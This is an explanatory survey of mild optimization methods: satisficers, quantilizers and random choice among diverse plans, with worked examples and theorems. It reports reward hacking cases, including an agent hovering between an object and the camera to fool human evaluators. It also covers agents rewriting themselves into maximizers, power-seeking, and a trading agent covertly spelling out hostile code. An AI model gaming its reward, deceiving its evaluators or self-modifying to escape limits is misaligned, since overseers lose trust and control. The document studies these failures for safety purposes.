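# Choosing at random among dissimilar plans as a way to limit optimization

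## What the proposal is and what it is meant to prevent

Many computer systems score each possible course of action and carry out the one with the highest score. Route finders, game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that draft several answers and return one all work this way. Here, "plan" means any option such a system chooses between, whether a single action, a sequence of actions, a policy (a rule that fixes an action for every situation) or a written answer.

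Planners usually rank plans by a proxy score, a quantity that a machine can compute and that only approximates a plan's true value. The true value is how good the plan is by the designers' actual aims, including those the score leaves out. A planner that always takes the top-scoring plan tends to choose one where the approximation is worst. One proposed remedy is for the planner to produce several plans that are good enough and unlike one another, then pick one at random to carry out.

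### How the highest score comes to mislead

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a student who is rewarded for good homework and may copy a classmate's answers instead of learning the material. Suppose the teacher marks by the share of correct answers and the student has four plans. Working alone would earn 80%, working with a friend 85%, asking the teacher for help 90%, and copying from the best pupil in the class 98%. Suppose also that the student learns more from the friend than alone, and most from the teacher. The mark is then a decent guide to learning across the first three plans, but it fails for copying, which a student who cares only about the mark will choose.

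In AI this is called reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy score with a plan whose true value is low. Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples of it. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

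Maximizing makes this worse. The proxy score of a plan *p* is *S*(*p*) = *V*(*p*) + *e*(*p*), where *V* is the true value and *e* is the error, positive for some plans and negative for others. If someone picks a plan without looking at the scores, the expected error is just the average error, which may well be zero. If someone picks the plan with the highest *S*, the selection favors plans with a high *e* as well as plans with a high *V*, so the chosen plan's score usually overstates its true value. When the errors vary much more than the true values do, most of the chosen plan's lead in score comes from error. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes choosing the top policy as a search for the policy with the most upward error in its estimated value.

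Goodhart's law holds that most measures of success stop being good measures once someone uses them as targets. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that the law, taken literally, would rule out training any agent on rewards. They suggest a softer reading, that the reward remains a good measure as long as the agent does not try too hard to optimize it. Every proposal to limit optimization depends on this softer reading being roughly right.

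Most recorded cases of reward hacking did little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when it would do a great deal. The paper models an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which this provably leads to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world beyond recognition. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe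 and yields valuable outcomes.

This is good support for limiting optimization in general, but somewhat weaker support for choosing plans by lot. In the model, the harmless random behavior comes from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes. A lottery among plans that a capable planner has already selected for their high scores is different, because the planner used its knowledge to choose every plan in the lottery.

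### Mild optimization, and why a threshold does not secure it

Designers would like an AI to practice mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal only as hard as needed, without searching for extreme solutions. The standard example comes from *Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops. It does not cover the galaxies with pink cars or keep working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score for painting the car.

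Mildness differs from having a low impact. An agent told to minimize its side effects might try as hard as it can to push them to zero, and if the measure of side effects had a subtle flaw, the agent would tend to find it. A mild optimizer tries less hard to optimize every measure it uses, including those its designers added for safety.

An obvious way to get mildness is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold. Arbital criticizes both ways of making this idea precise.

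The first way is to cap the score. The agent gets 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so more pink cars add nothing to its score. But the agent can never be quite certain that a car is pink, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks one with a 0.999 chance. If using a little more energy always raises the probability slightly, an agent that maximizes this capped score will use all the energy it can reach.

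The second way is to set a threshold on the expected score, so that any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car is acceptable. The agent can then choose a mild plan, because the threshold removes the pressure toward extreme plans, but it doesn't rule them out. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets the threshold, regardless of its effects on the galaxy.

One plan that clears the bar deserves particular attention, which is to hand the task to a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, observes that, for a given score *U*,

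E[*U* | the agent maximizes *U*] ≥ E[*U* | the agent satisfices *U*],

leaving aside cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer could reach its target by its own work, it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer, and for a program that can rewrite itself this may be the easier route. A reader of the post supplied a case where it is the only route. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins she may take 9, or decline and get 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expectation would be exactly 9. Rewriting herself is the plan that passes.

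Other readers objected that an agent whose utility stops rising at the target gains nothing by changing itself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, so it has the same problem as the capped score. A better objection is that a satisficer in the second sense does not favor becoming a maximizer over any other plan that passes. That seems correct, and it makes the word "want" in the title too strong. But the threshold still does not exclude extreme plans, so something else has to determine which of the passing plans the agent carries out.

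### The four steps

The proposal fills that gap with variety and chance:

1. Generate a pool of candidate plans.
2. Discard every candidate whose proxy score falls below an acceptability threshold.
3. From those that remain, keep *k* plans that lie far apart by a diversity metric, a formula for how different two plans, or the members of a set of plans, are.
4. Pick one of the *k* at random and execute it.

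The proposal is meant to keep an error in the score from determining the outcome by itself. In the homework example, the student would copy some of the time, whereas a student who only maximized marks would always copy.

No published text seems to propose exactly these four steps as a safety measure. The closest is a design by Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent looks for policies whose observed reward reaches a threshold, with each policy drawing its reward from a separate set of states, and then selects one at random. They offer the definition "for theoretical purposes only", because implementing it would require far too much data and computation. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, from the SatisfIA research project on agents that aim at a target value instead of a maximum, points out that usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, will maximize a given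 function, while a great many will reach a target. Designers can use this freedom to make the agent safer, and the paper mentions choosing at random as one way to do so, alongside explicit criteria such as limited impact.

The parts of the proposal come mostly from separate literatures. The threshold comes from research on satisficing. Random choice as a safeguard comes mainly from work on the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of plans. The methods for finding sets of dissimilar plans come from automated planning and reinforcement learning, where researchers have mostly developed them for other purposes.

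### What the recipe leaves open

As it stands the recipe is a template, and its effect depends on how a designer fills it in.

The source of the candidates probably matters most. They may come from a base distribution, which is a trusted source of plans, such as what people would do, with a probability for each plan. Extreme plans are then rare even before scoring. If the candidates come from a search for high scores instead, the pool can consist largely of exploits, and a random choice from it will usually execute one. Best-of-n, a common procedure with language models, also begins by drawing *n* candidates, but it then returns the one with the highest proxy score rather than choosing at random.

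*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives to reach a cherry, or he survives to reach an apple. An agent that picks an ending uniformly at random keeps Pac-Man alive two times in three, because he survives in two of the three endings. Turner and Tadepalli use such cases to argue that maximizers are not the only agents that tend to stay alive and keep options open, which they call power-seeking. The random case is mathematically trivial, as they acknowledge, but it matters for choosing plans at random. If most of the plans on the list involve acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, most of the plans drawn will too.

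The designer must also decide what the diversity metric compares. Copying from a classmate and copying from a website involve different steps, but neither teaches the student anything. A metric that compares steps counts them as two plans, while one that compares what the student ends up knowing counts them as one. Dissimilar plans can also all be unsafe. SatisfIA describes an agent tasked with returning the Earth's mean temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could get the right temperature on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project presents this as a method to avoid. The second step of the recipe would remove both plans if the score measured how far each plan alone lands from the target, but it would not remove two ruinous plans that both scored well.

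A designer can leave the final choice among the plans to a lottery or give it to a person. A person might notice that one of the plans is a cheat, while a lottery adds no information about true value. But people can be deceived, sometimes by systems that weren't designed to deceive. Krakovna and colleagues report that an agent trained on human judgments to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the evaluator believe it had succeeded. A person who picks the most attractive of *k* plans is also maximizing again, over a short list, with how good a plan looks as the new proxy score.

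*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* acknowledges that randomizing makes an agent less useful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers will not be cost-effective safety measures, because they restrict planning on every task, including those where hard optimization would do no harm. It also notes that most designs for limiting optimization had not yet been tried in frontier systems.

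Whether the proposal's benefits justify its drawbacks depends on what the random choice achieves by itself and what the diversity requirement then adds or removes. The random choice limits how often the planner executes any one plan on the list, while the diversity requirement changes which plans are on the list. If the acceptable candidates include many variants of a single exploit, the requirement can remove some of them and leave more places for honest plans. But if the candidates are mostly ordinary plans that resemble one another, with one bizarre exploit among them, the requirement will tend to discard the ordinary plans as near-duplicates and keep the exploit, which makes the planner more likely to choose it.

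## The quantilizer: random choice from the best fraction of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Her paper *Quantilizers* (2016) opens with a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. According to MIRI's *New paper*, a quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions would behave like a compromise between a person and such a maximizer.

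The quantilizer takes candidate plans from a source, keeps those above a cut-off and picks one at random, but it does not require the plans to be dissimilar. Its mathematics therefore shows what random choice can achieve without that requirement when people have reason to trust the source of the plans.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under the base distribution, and let *q* be a fraction between 0 and 1. A quantilizer works in three steps:

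1. Rank the plans by proxy score.
2. Go down the list from the top, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches *q*.
3. Draw one of the plans counted so far, giving each its base probability divided by *q*.

If the last plan would take the total past *q*, the agent counts only enough of that plan's probability to reach *q*. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards 0, the agent turns into a maximizer, though only over plans that the base distribution could produce.

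Suppose a program has to cut an office building's electricity bill. The base distribution is what building managers would do, and the proxy score is the percentage by which the bill falls. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | Probability at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the meter | 0.01 | 90 | 0.05 |
| Insulate and fit a heat pump | 0.03 | 40 | 0.15 |
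| Negotiate a cheaper tariff | 0.06 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Put the lights on motion sensors | 0.10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Turn the thermostat down | 0.10 | 15 | 0 |
| Replace old bulbs | 0.15 | 12 | 0 |
| Service the air conditioning | 0.15 | 8 | 0 |
| Switch computers off at night | 0.15 | 6 | 0 |
| Put up reminder notices | 0.15 | 2 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The top four plans have a combined base probability of 0.2. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 therefore chooses among those four, each with five times its base probability, whereas a maximizer would tamper with the meter every time.

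Suppose tampering carries risks of fire and prosecution that the designers would count as a loss of 400 points, and the other nine plans have no hidden losses. The averages then depend on *q* as follows.

| *q* | Average proxy score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 11.6 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 19.2 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 29.5 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 40 | −1 |
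| 0.01 (always tampers) | 90 | 400 | −310 |

Some selection helps here, but too much makes the results much worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same pattern. A text generator produces three possible answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the generator's ordinary output, reward correlates positively with acceptability, so the reward model looks reliable, but it gives its highest score to the rare bad answer. Ordinary output has an average acceptability of 0.743. A maximizer would always choose the third answer, with an acceptability of 0.4. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would give the first answer 96% of the time and the third 4% of the time, for an average of 0.88.

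How small *q* can safely be depends on the errors in the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews theoretical results on selecting an ever smaller top fraction. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, shrinking the fraction remains useful. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme successes, shrinking it first stops helping and eventually lowers the expected true value.

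### The cap on any one plan

Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer executes plan *a*. For every plan,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Plans above the cut-off get probability *D*(*a*)/*q*, and plans below it get 0. A plan that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most *D*(*a*)/*q* because only part of its base probability was counted. The density ratio *Q*(*a*)/*D*(*a*) therefore never exceeds 1/*q*, so the agent is at most 1/*q* times as likely to execute any given plan as it would be if it sampled from the base distribution.

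A limit on expected harm follows in one line. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of a plan, meaning the amount by which its proxy score overstates its true value, and suppose for now that this is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

E[*c* | quantilizer] ≤ (1/*q*) × E[*c* | base distribution].

With *q* = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with *q* = 0.01, at most 100 times. In the office example, the expected hidden cost rose by a factor of exactly 1/*q* at every setting, because only the top plan had a hidden cost.

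This holds even if nobody knows which plans are the harmful ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The person picking will very probably get a sound one without inspecting any. The survey also rearranges the formula to set *q* equal to the base distribution's average error divided by *r*, the largest expected overestimate one can tolerate.

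The bound, though, is a multiple of the base distribution's average hidden cost. If that average is 4 points, a hundredfold increase allows 400. The guarantee therefore means little unless the base distribution is already very safe or *q* is not very small.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most some number *k*. Taylor also proved that, among all rules that keep the expected hidden cost to at most *k*/*q* for every such cost function, the *q*-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score.

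To see why, imagine an adversary who knows the rule and chooses where to put the hidden cost, subject only to the limit *k* on the base average. Suppose the rule executes some plan *a*\* with a probability *P*(*a*\*) greater than *D*(*a*\*)/*q*. The adversary can set *c*(*a*\*) = *k*/*D*(*a*\*) and every other plan's cost to zero, which keeps the base average at exactly *k*. The rule's expected cost is then *P*(*a*\*) × *k*/*D*(*a*\*), which is more than *k*/*q*, so the rule breaks the guarantee. Any rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore give each plan a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap because it gives the best plan the most probability allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

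The adversary is also the reason the choice has to be random. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, asked why the agent should not always take the plan at the 95th percentile. In the office example, that plan is to negotiate a cheaper tariff, which looks moderate and sensible but has a base probability of 0.06. Always choosing it gives a density ratio of almost 17, so an adversary with a budget of *k* = 4 could hide a loss of nearly 67 points in it. In the worst case, this rule yields a true value of about −37, compared with 9.5 for the quantilizer with *q* = 0.2.

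Another reader of the post suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead, to avoid the very top. If the program never tampers with the meter and gives the spare probability to the next plan down, the thermostat, the average score falls from 29.5 to 25.75. The density ratio still reaches 5, so the adversary can still impose a cost of 20, and the guaranteed true value drops from 9.5 to 5.75. In the example as stated, the change would work very well, because the hidden cost is on the top plan and the program would avoid it entirely. Cutting off the top is sensible for designers who have reason to think that errors concentrate there, while the theorem covers designers who don't know where the errors are.

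### When hidden value can be positive as well

Real plans have unscored benefits as well as unscored harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines how much of the guarantee still holds when the mathematics allows for both. It defines a robust reward problem as a set of plans, an explicit reward *U* that the agent can see, a set of possible implicit rewards *I* that it cannot see, and a distribution *D* of human demonstrations. Performance is *U* + *I*. The demonstrations are "*k*-adequate" if the implicit reward averages at least −*k* over them. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then show it in the demonstrations.

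Which rule has the best guarantee depends on the limits to the implicit reward:

| What the designers know about *I* | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| It never exceeds some limit *b* | A quantilizer | E[*U* \| quantilizer] − *k*/*q* − *b*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| It never falls below −*b* | Maximization or imitation | The larger of max *U* − *b* and E[*U* \| *D*] − *k* |
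| It has no limit on either side | Imitation | E[*U* \| *D*] − *k* |

When *b* = 0, the first case is Taylor's. If *b* is positive, the guarantee weakens, because hidden benefits in the plans the quantilizer drops can offset hidden losses in the plans it keeps. The demonstrations then look adequate on average, even though the part the quantilizer uses is bad. In the office example with *q* = 0.5, allowing each plan up to 10 points of hidden benefit lowers the guarantee from 11.2 to 1.2.

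In the second case, hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not. If no plan in the office example can hide a loss of more than 50 points, the maximizer has the best guarantee, at 90 − 50 = 40. If hidden losses can reach 400 points, the maximizer's guarantee falls to −310, and imitation is best with 7.6. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 then does worse than both, with a guarantee of 19.2 − 400 = −380.8, because an adversary can assign a loss of 400 to every plan the quantilizer might execute and offset those losses with large hidden benefits in the plans it never executes.

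Carey's theorem for this case says that no rule can guarantee more than either of the two figures, which is too strong. The proof shows that an adversary can limit any rule to a weighted average of the two, which can exceed the smaller one. No rule can therefore guarantee more than the larger figure, which is enough to conclude that quantilizing is not the best choice here.

In the third case, every rule except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. Any other rule executes some plan more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The adversary assigns an enormous loss to the first plan and a matching benefit to the second.

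So the case for quantilizers depends on the assumption that hidden value has an upper limit, which is more plausible for some tasks than others. A program that manages office lighting has few chances to do enormous good that goes unscored, but an agent that makes consequential decisions in the wider world has many. The distant effects of ordinary actions there may be very good or very bad, and they may roughly cancel out among human actions but not in the fraction that a quantilizer selects. Taylor recognized this problem, and MIRI reports her result that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

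All these results concern the worst case, and a rule without a guarantee may still do well in practice. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers outperformed maximizers even on tasks where they had no such guarantee, though their results against imitation were mixed.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Most of the safety comes from the base distribution. MIRI gives the example of an AI system for curing cancer. Lowering the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness might score well. A quantilizer protects against this strategy only if the base distribution makes it very unlikely, so that the quantilizer rarely chooses it.

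The usual way suggested to get a trusted distribution is to record people doing the task and train a model to imitate them. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes how a developer could train an imitator that seems safe, sample from it to estimate the score at the chosen percentile, and then draw new samples until one exceeds that score. A simpler version draws *N* plans and picks at random among the *k* best, which makes any plan at most *N*/*k* times as likely as it was under the imitator.

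The inequality, however, compares the quantilizer with the model's distribution, not with the people the model imitates. If the model produces a dangerous plan more often than people would, the quantilizer multiplies that higher rate. Another commenter on the post worries that language models have learned from a great deal of fiction, which can skew what they treat as things people would do. Evaluating the guarantee also requires an estimate of the average hidden cost under the base distribution. If the plans with the highest cost are very rare, a sample of a few thousand may not contain any of them.

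The cap limits good plans as much as bad ones. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. The AI trains a distribution to imitate how people fill in the grid, but the imitation rarely gets the puzzle right because the AI cannot reproduce their reasoning. If the imitation solves one puzzle in 10,000, a quantilizer that uses it as the base distribution with *q* = 0.01 solves at most one in 100, even though the AI could solve all of them. Making *q* small enough to fix this gives up most of the protection against hidden harms.

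*Embedded Agency* describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance as the operator turns it, but also raises the risk until something fails, possibly without warning. In the office example, an operator who saw only the proxy score would watch it rise from 19.2 to 29.5 to 39 as *q* fell, with no sign that the true value had gone negative. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting *q* from a generalization bound, a mathematical limit on how far a learned estimate of value may be off on new cases. The agent would then optimize less in unfamiliar territory, where it knows little about the designers' aims. Replacing a guess about *q* with an assumption about the learning process is probably an improvement, but the bound still has to hold in the unfamiliar cases.

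### Repeated choices

The cap applies to a single draw, but an agent that acts for a long time makes many draws. If it quantilizes each of *n* decisions separately, the density ratio for the whole sequence can reach (1/*q*)ⁿ.

Suppose there are two decisions, each to name a number between 0 and 1. The score is the sum of the two numbers, and the base distribution is uniform. With *q* = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately always names two numbers above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the pair as a single plan picks at random from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5. If harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, the first agent causes 64 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and the second causes 8 times as much.

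If the costs of the separate decisions add up, the total still rises at most 1/*q*-fold and the agent can safely quantilize one decision at a time. Taylor constructed a case where that assumption can fail badly. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spelled out the code of a hostile AI, the result would be catastrophic. Each trade has a base probability of one half, so its density ratio is at most 2, and an auditor who checked the trades one by one would find nothing unusual. But the density ratio of the whole sequence is 2 to the power of a million. Quantilizing the trades independently would not produce this sequence, but a check that assumes additive costs would pass an agent that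 did produce it.

The obvious remedy is to treat the whole course of action as one plan and quantilize once. This restores the bound but makes the agent much weaker. If an overall factor of 1,000 is spread evenly over 1,000 decisions, each decision is allowed a factor of only about 1.007, so the agent would be sampling almost exactly from the base distribution at every step.

An intermediate approach assumes that harm comes from the states the agent passes through, each of which carries an unknown penalty. Two 2018 posts by Vanessa Kosoy, listed in *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, develop the theory for such settings. When the agent knows how its actions change the state, it can compute the best policy in a reasonable time, much as an ordinary planner can. But the method does not help in the trading example unless the description of the state includes the file on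 the other computer.

### A maximizer with a short message

The same index includes a 2021 post whose title equates a quantilizer with an optimizer with a bounded amount of output. The argument compares a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ to a perfect maximizer that must specify its plan in about *n* bits.

The argued equivalence between quantilizers and maximizers with limited output runs in both directions. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strings of bits, read as instructions. The best plan that *n* bits can specify has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer that selects from the top 2⁻ⁿ of all plans will do about as well or better. Conversely, suppose a random number generator with a fixed starting point produces a long list of plans. If the list is a few times longer than 2ⁿ entries, at least one entry will almost certainly belong to the top 2⁻ⁿ. A maximizer can name that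 entry by its position in the list, which takes about *n* bits plus a constant, so it does about as well as the quantilizer. On this view, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 would be equivalent to a maximizer that may send its operators a message of about 10 bits. The objector concluded that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with that approach.

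The mathematics looks right, but the conclusion depends on the base distribution. A random string of bits may encode anything, including a short program that does something terrible. If the base distribution is people's behavior, however, the bits can only select among things that people might do. In an example from one reply on the forum, people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 that imitates them is equivalent to an imitator plus a superintelligence that supplies two bits, which serve only as the imitator's random seed. That seems a fairly safe use of a superintelligence.

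The equivalence also applies only to the score, not to hidden harm. A maximizer choosing from a fixed, known list always executes the same plan, and an adversary can make that plan harmful. Drawing a new random list each time restores the bound, because a plan can be the best of *N* random draws at most *N* times as often as the base distribution produces it.

The objection does show how quickly the protection weakens. Each additional bit of selection doubles the factor by which hidden harm can increase. Ten bits allow a factor of about a thousand, and forty bits allow a factor of about a trillion. A task that people would succeed at once in a trillion attempts needs about forty bits, which leaves the guarantee very weak.

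### Whether it would build a maximizer

A satisficer's threshold allows it to meet its target by handing the task to a maximizer. MIRI answers that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. A quantilizer will seldom delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. Under the cap, if people would delegate in one case in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so in at most one in 10,000.

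This answer is sound when delegation is rare in the base distribution. It is weaker where people routinely give work to optimizing software, because delegating the task is then a common human plan, and probably a high-scoring one.

*Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilizing procedure when it improves itself or builds other agents. The cap makes rare modifications unlikely, but many ordinary-looking changes to the agent's code could weaken the cap. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* replied that quantilizing agents can be stable under self-modification, and pointed to work by Alex Appel that was unpublished at the time.

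### Probability without distance

A quantilizer needs a score and a base probability for each plan. It does not use a measure of how different two plans are, and neither the bound nor the optimality theorem involves one.

This helps when some plans are near-copies of others. A parent commenting on *Explained simply quantilizers* gives their children points for trying new foods, and often ends up arguing with them about which trivial changes make an old food count as new. The parent wondered whether a superintelligence could likewise fill the list with thousands of trivial variations on one effective, dangerous plan. This trick fails against a quantilizer with a fixed base distribution. If there are 100 ways to tamper with the electricity meter, differing only in the choice of screwdriver, their combined base probability is still 0.01, and at *q* = 0.2 the program still tampers 5% of the time.

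The result is very different if the program counts every entry on a list equally, ignoring how likely a person would be to produce it. With 100 versions of tampering and the nine other plans, the list has 109 entries. The top fifth is about 22 entries, all of them ways of tampering with the meter.

Even with a trusted base distribution, the top fraction may contain very little variety. If building managers tend to write to their supplier, the best-scoring fifth of their plans could be hundreds of letters asking for the same cheaper tariff in slightly different words. The quantilizer would draw one of these letters at random and keep every probability within the cap, but the building would end up on the same tariff whichever letter it drew.

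## An agent that samples among policies with separate sources of reward

Choosing at random among candidate policies changes little when most of them are effectively the same. Everitt and colleagues encountered this problem with agents that learn from faulty rewards and have no trusted distribution to sample from. They explicitly required the candidate policies to earn their reward in different places, and proved how much protection this gives.

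### False rewards in a few states

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between the states of its environment, receives a reward in each, and learns which actions earn the most reward. In this model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, and a state is corrupt if its two rewards differ. For example, a household robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower, so that the robot observes the maximum reward whenever it stands there. The model also covers a poorly chosen reward function and an agent that takes control of its own reward channel.

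The measure of performance is regret, which is how much less true reward per step the agent collects in the long run than the best policy would. A regret of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The theorems concern the worst-case regret over all the environments the agent might be in.

If nothing limits the corruption, no agent can do well in every environment. Any environment has a mirror image in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead can't know whether the reward for cakes is the false one.

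The positive results therefore assume that at most *m* of the *N* states are corrupt. The first result also assumes an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state indefinitely, and where good states are common. For every level δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half the states, for example, have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Everitt and colleagues concede that agents can rarely stay in one state outside toy problems. They chose not to assume that the error in each state is small, because in their examples the observed reward in a corrupt state is high when the true reward is close to 0.

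Even in an easy environment, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret of 1 − 1/*N*, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence, and maximizes expected true reward, can do just as badly. It has no data to distinguish corrupt states from uncorrupted ones, so it prefers the observed value that it expects to go with the highest true reward, and a corrupt state may have that value.

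### Picking a state at random

The simple version of the sampling agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays.

Because good states are common, the list has at least (1 − δ)*N* entries. At most *m* of them are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *m*/((1 − δ)*N*). In every other case the agent earns at least δ per step. This gives

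regret ≤ 1 − δ × (1 − *m*/((1 − δ)*N*)).

A higher threshold raises the reward from the honest states on the list but also shortens the list, which makes the corrupt ones a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*m*/*N*), for which

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(*m*/*N*))².

In the example that Everitt and colleagues give, at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt and the regret is at most about 0.06. With 1,000 states and one of them corrupt, the threshold is 0.968. About 32 states pass it, so the agent ends up in the corrupt one roughly 3% of the time at most. Because of the square root, the guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads:

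| Corrupt share of states | Best threshold δ | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Two features of the model make these figures look better than they might be in practice. Rewards cannot fall below 0, so in a corrupt state the agent loses only the reward it misses. If real outcomes ran from −400 to 100 points, a regret of 0.06 on the rescaled range would be a loss of 30 points. The bound also depends on the number of states, which varies with how the designer describes the world. If the description records the water temperature to the nearest degree, the shower alone could account for forty corrupt states. The simple agent is in effect a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every state the same probability, so it is vulnerable to large numbers of nearly identical states.

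As with the quantilizer, the random choice protects against errors in the worst possible places. If the corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing at random would not help, since every high-reward state would be an equally good choice. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that takes about *n* log *n* steps on average for *n* items but up to *n*² for certain orderings. Shuffling the items first protects it against someone who deliberately supplies one of those orderings.

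### Why ordinary exploration noise does not help

Reinforcement learning agents already make some choices by chance. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but on a small share of steps it picks any action at random. A softmax agent may take any action, with a probability that rises steeply with the action's estimated value. Both choose among actions one step at a time, which gives much weaker protection than choosing among states.

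In a small example environment, an honest state has a reward of 0.99, and a corrupt state has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One of 100 actions leads to the honest state, and the other 99 lead to the corrupt one. An epsilon-greedy agent that acts at random in 10% of steps takes the good action in 0.1% of steps. A softmax agent rates the good action slightly below each of the others and so chooses it less than 1% of the time. The sampling agent picks each of the two states on its list with probability ½, however many actions lead to either, so its average true reward is 0.495.

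### Many routes to one false reward

Most environments do not let an agent earn much by standing still, so it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues explain why picking at random from all policies with a high observed reward usually gives no good guarantee. If a single corrupt state has a high reward and there are many ways to reach and leave it, many different policies will collect a high reward from that state, while policies that earn their reward elsewhere may score too low to be included.

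Suppose the household robot finds twenty policies that pass, and all of them end in the shower, some through the kitchen and others through the garden or the attic. If the robot picks one uniformly at random, each policy has a 5% chance of being executed, but the robot ends up in the shower every time. Requiring the policies to use different movements would not help, because their routes already differ.

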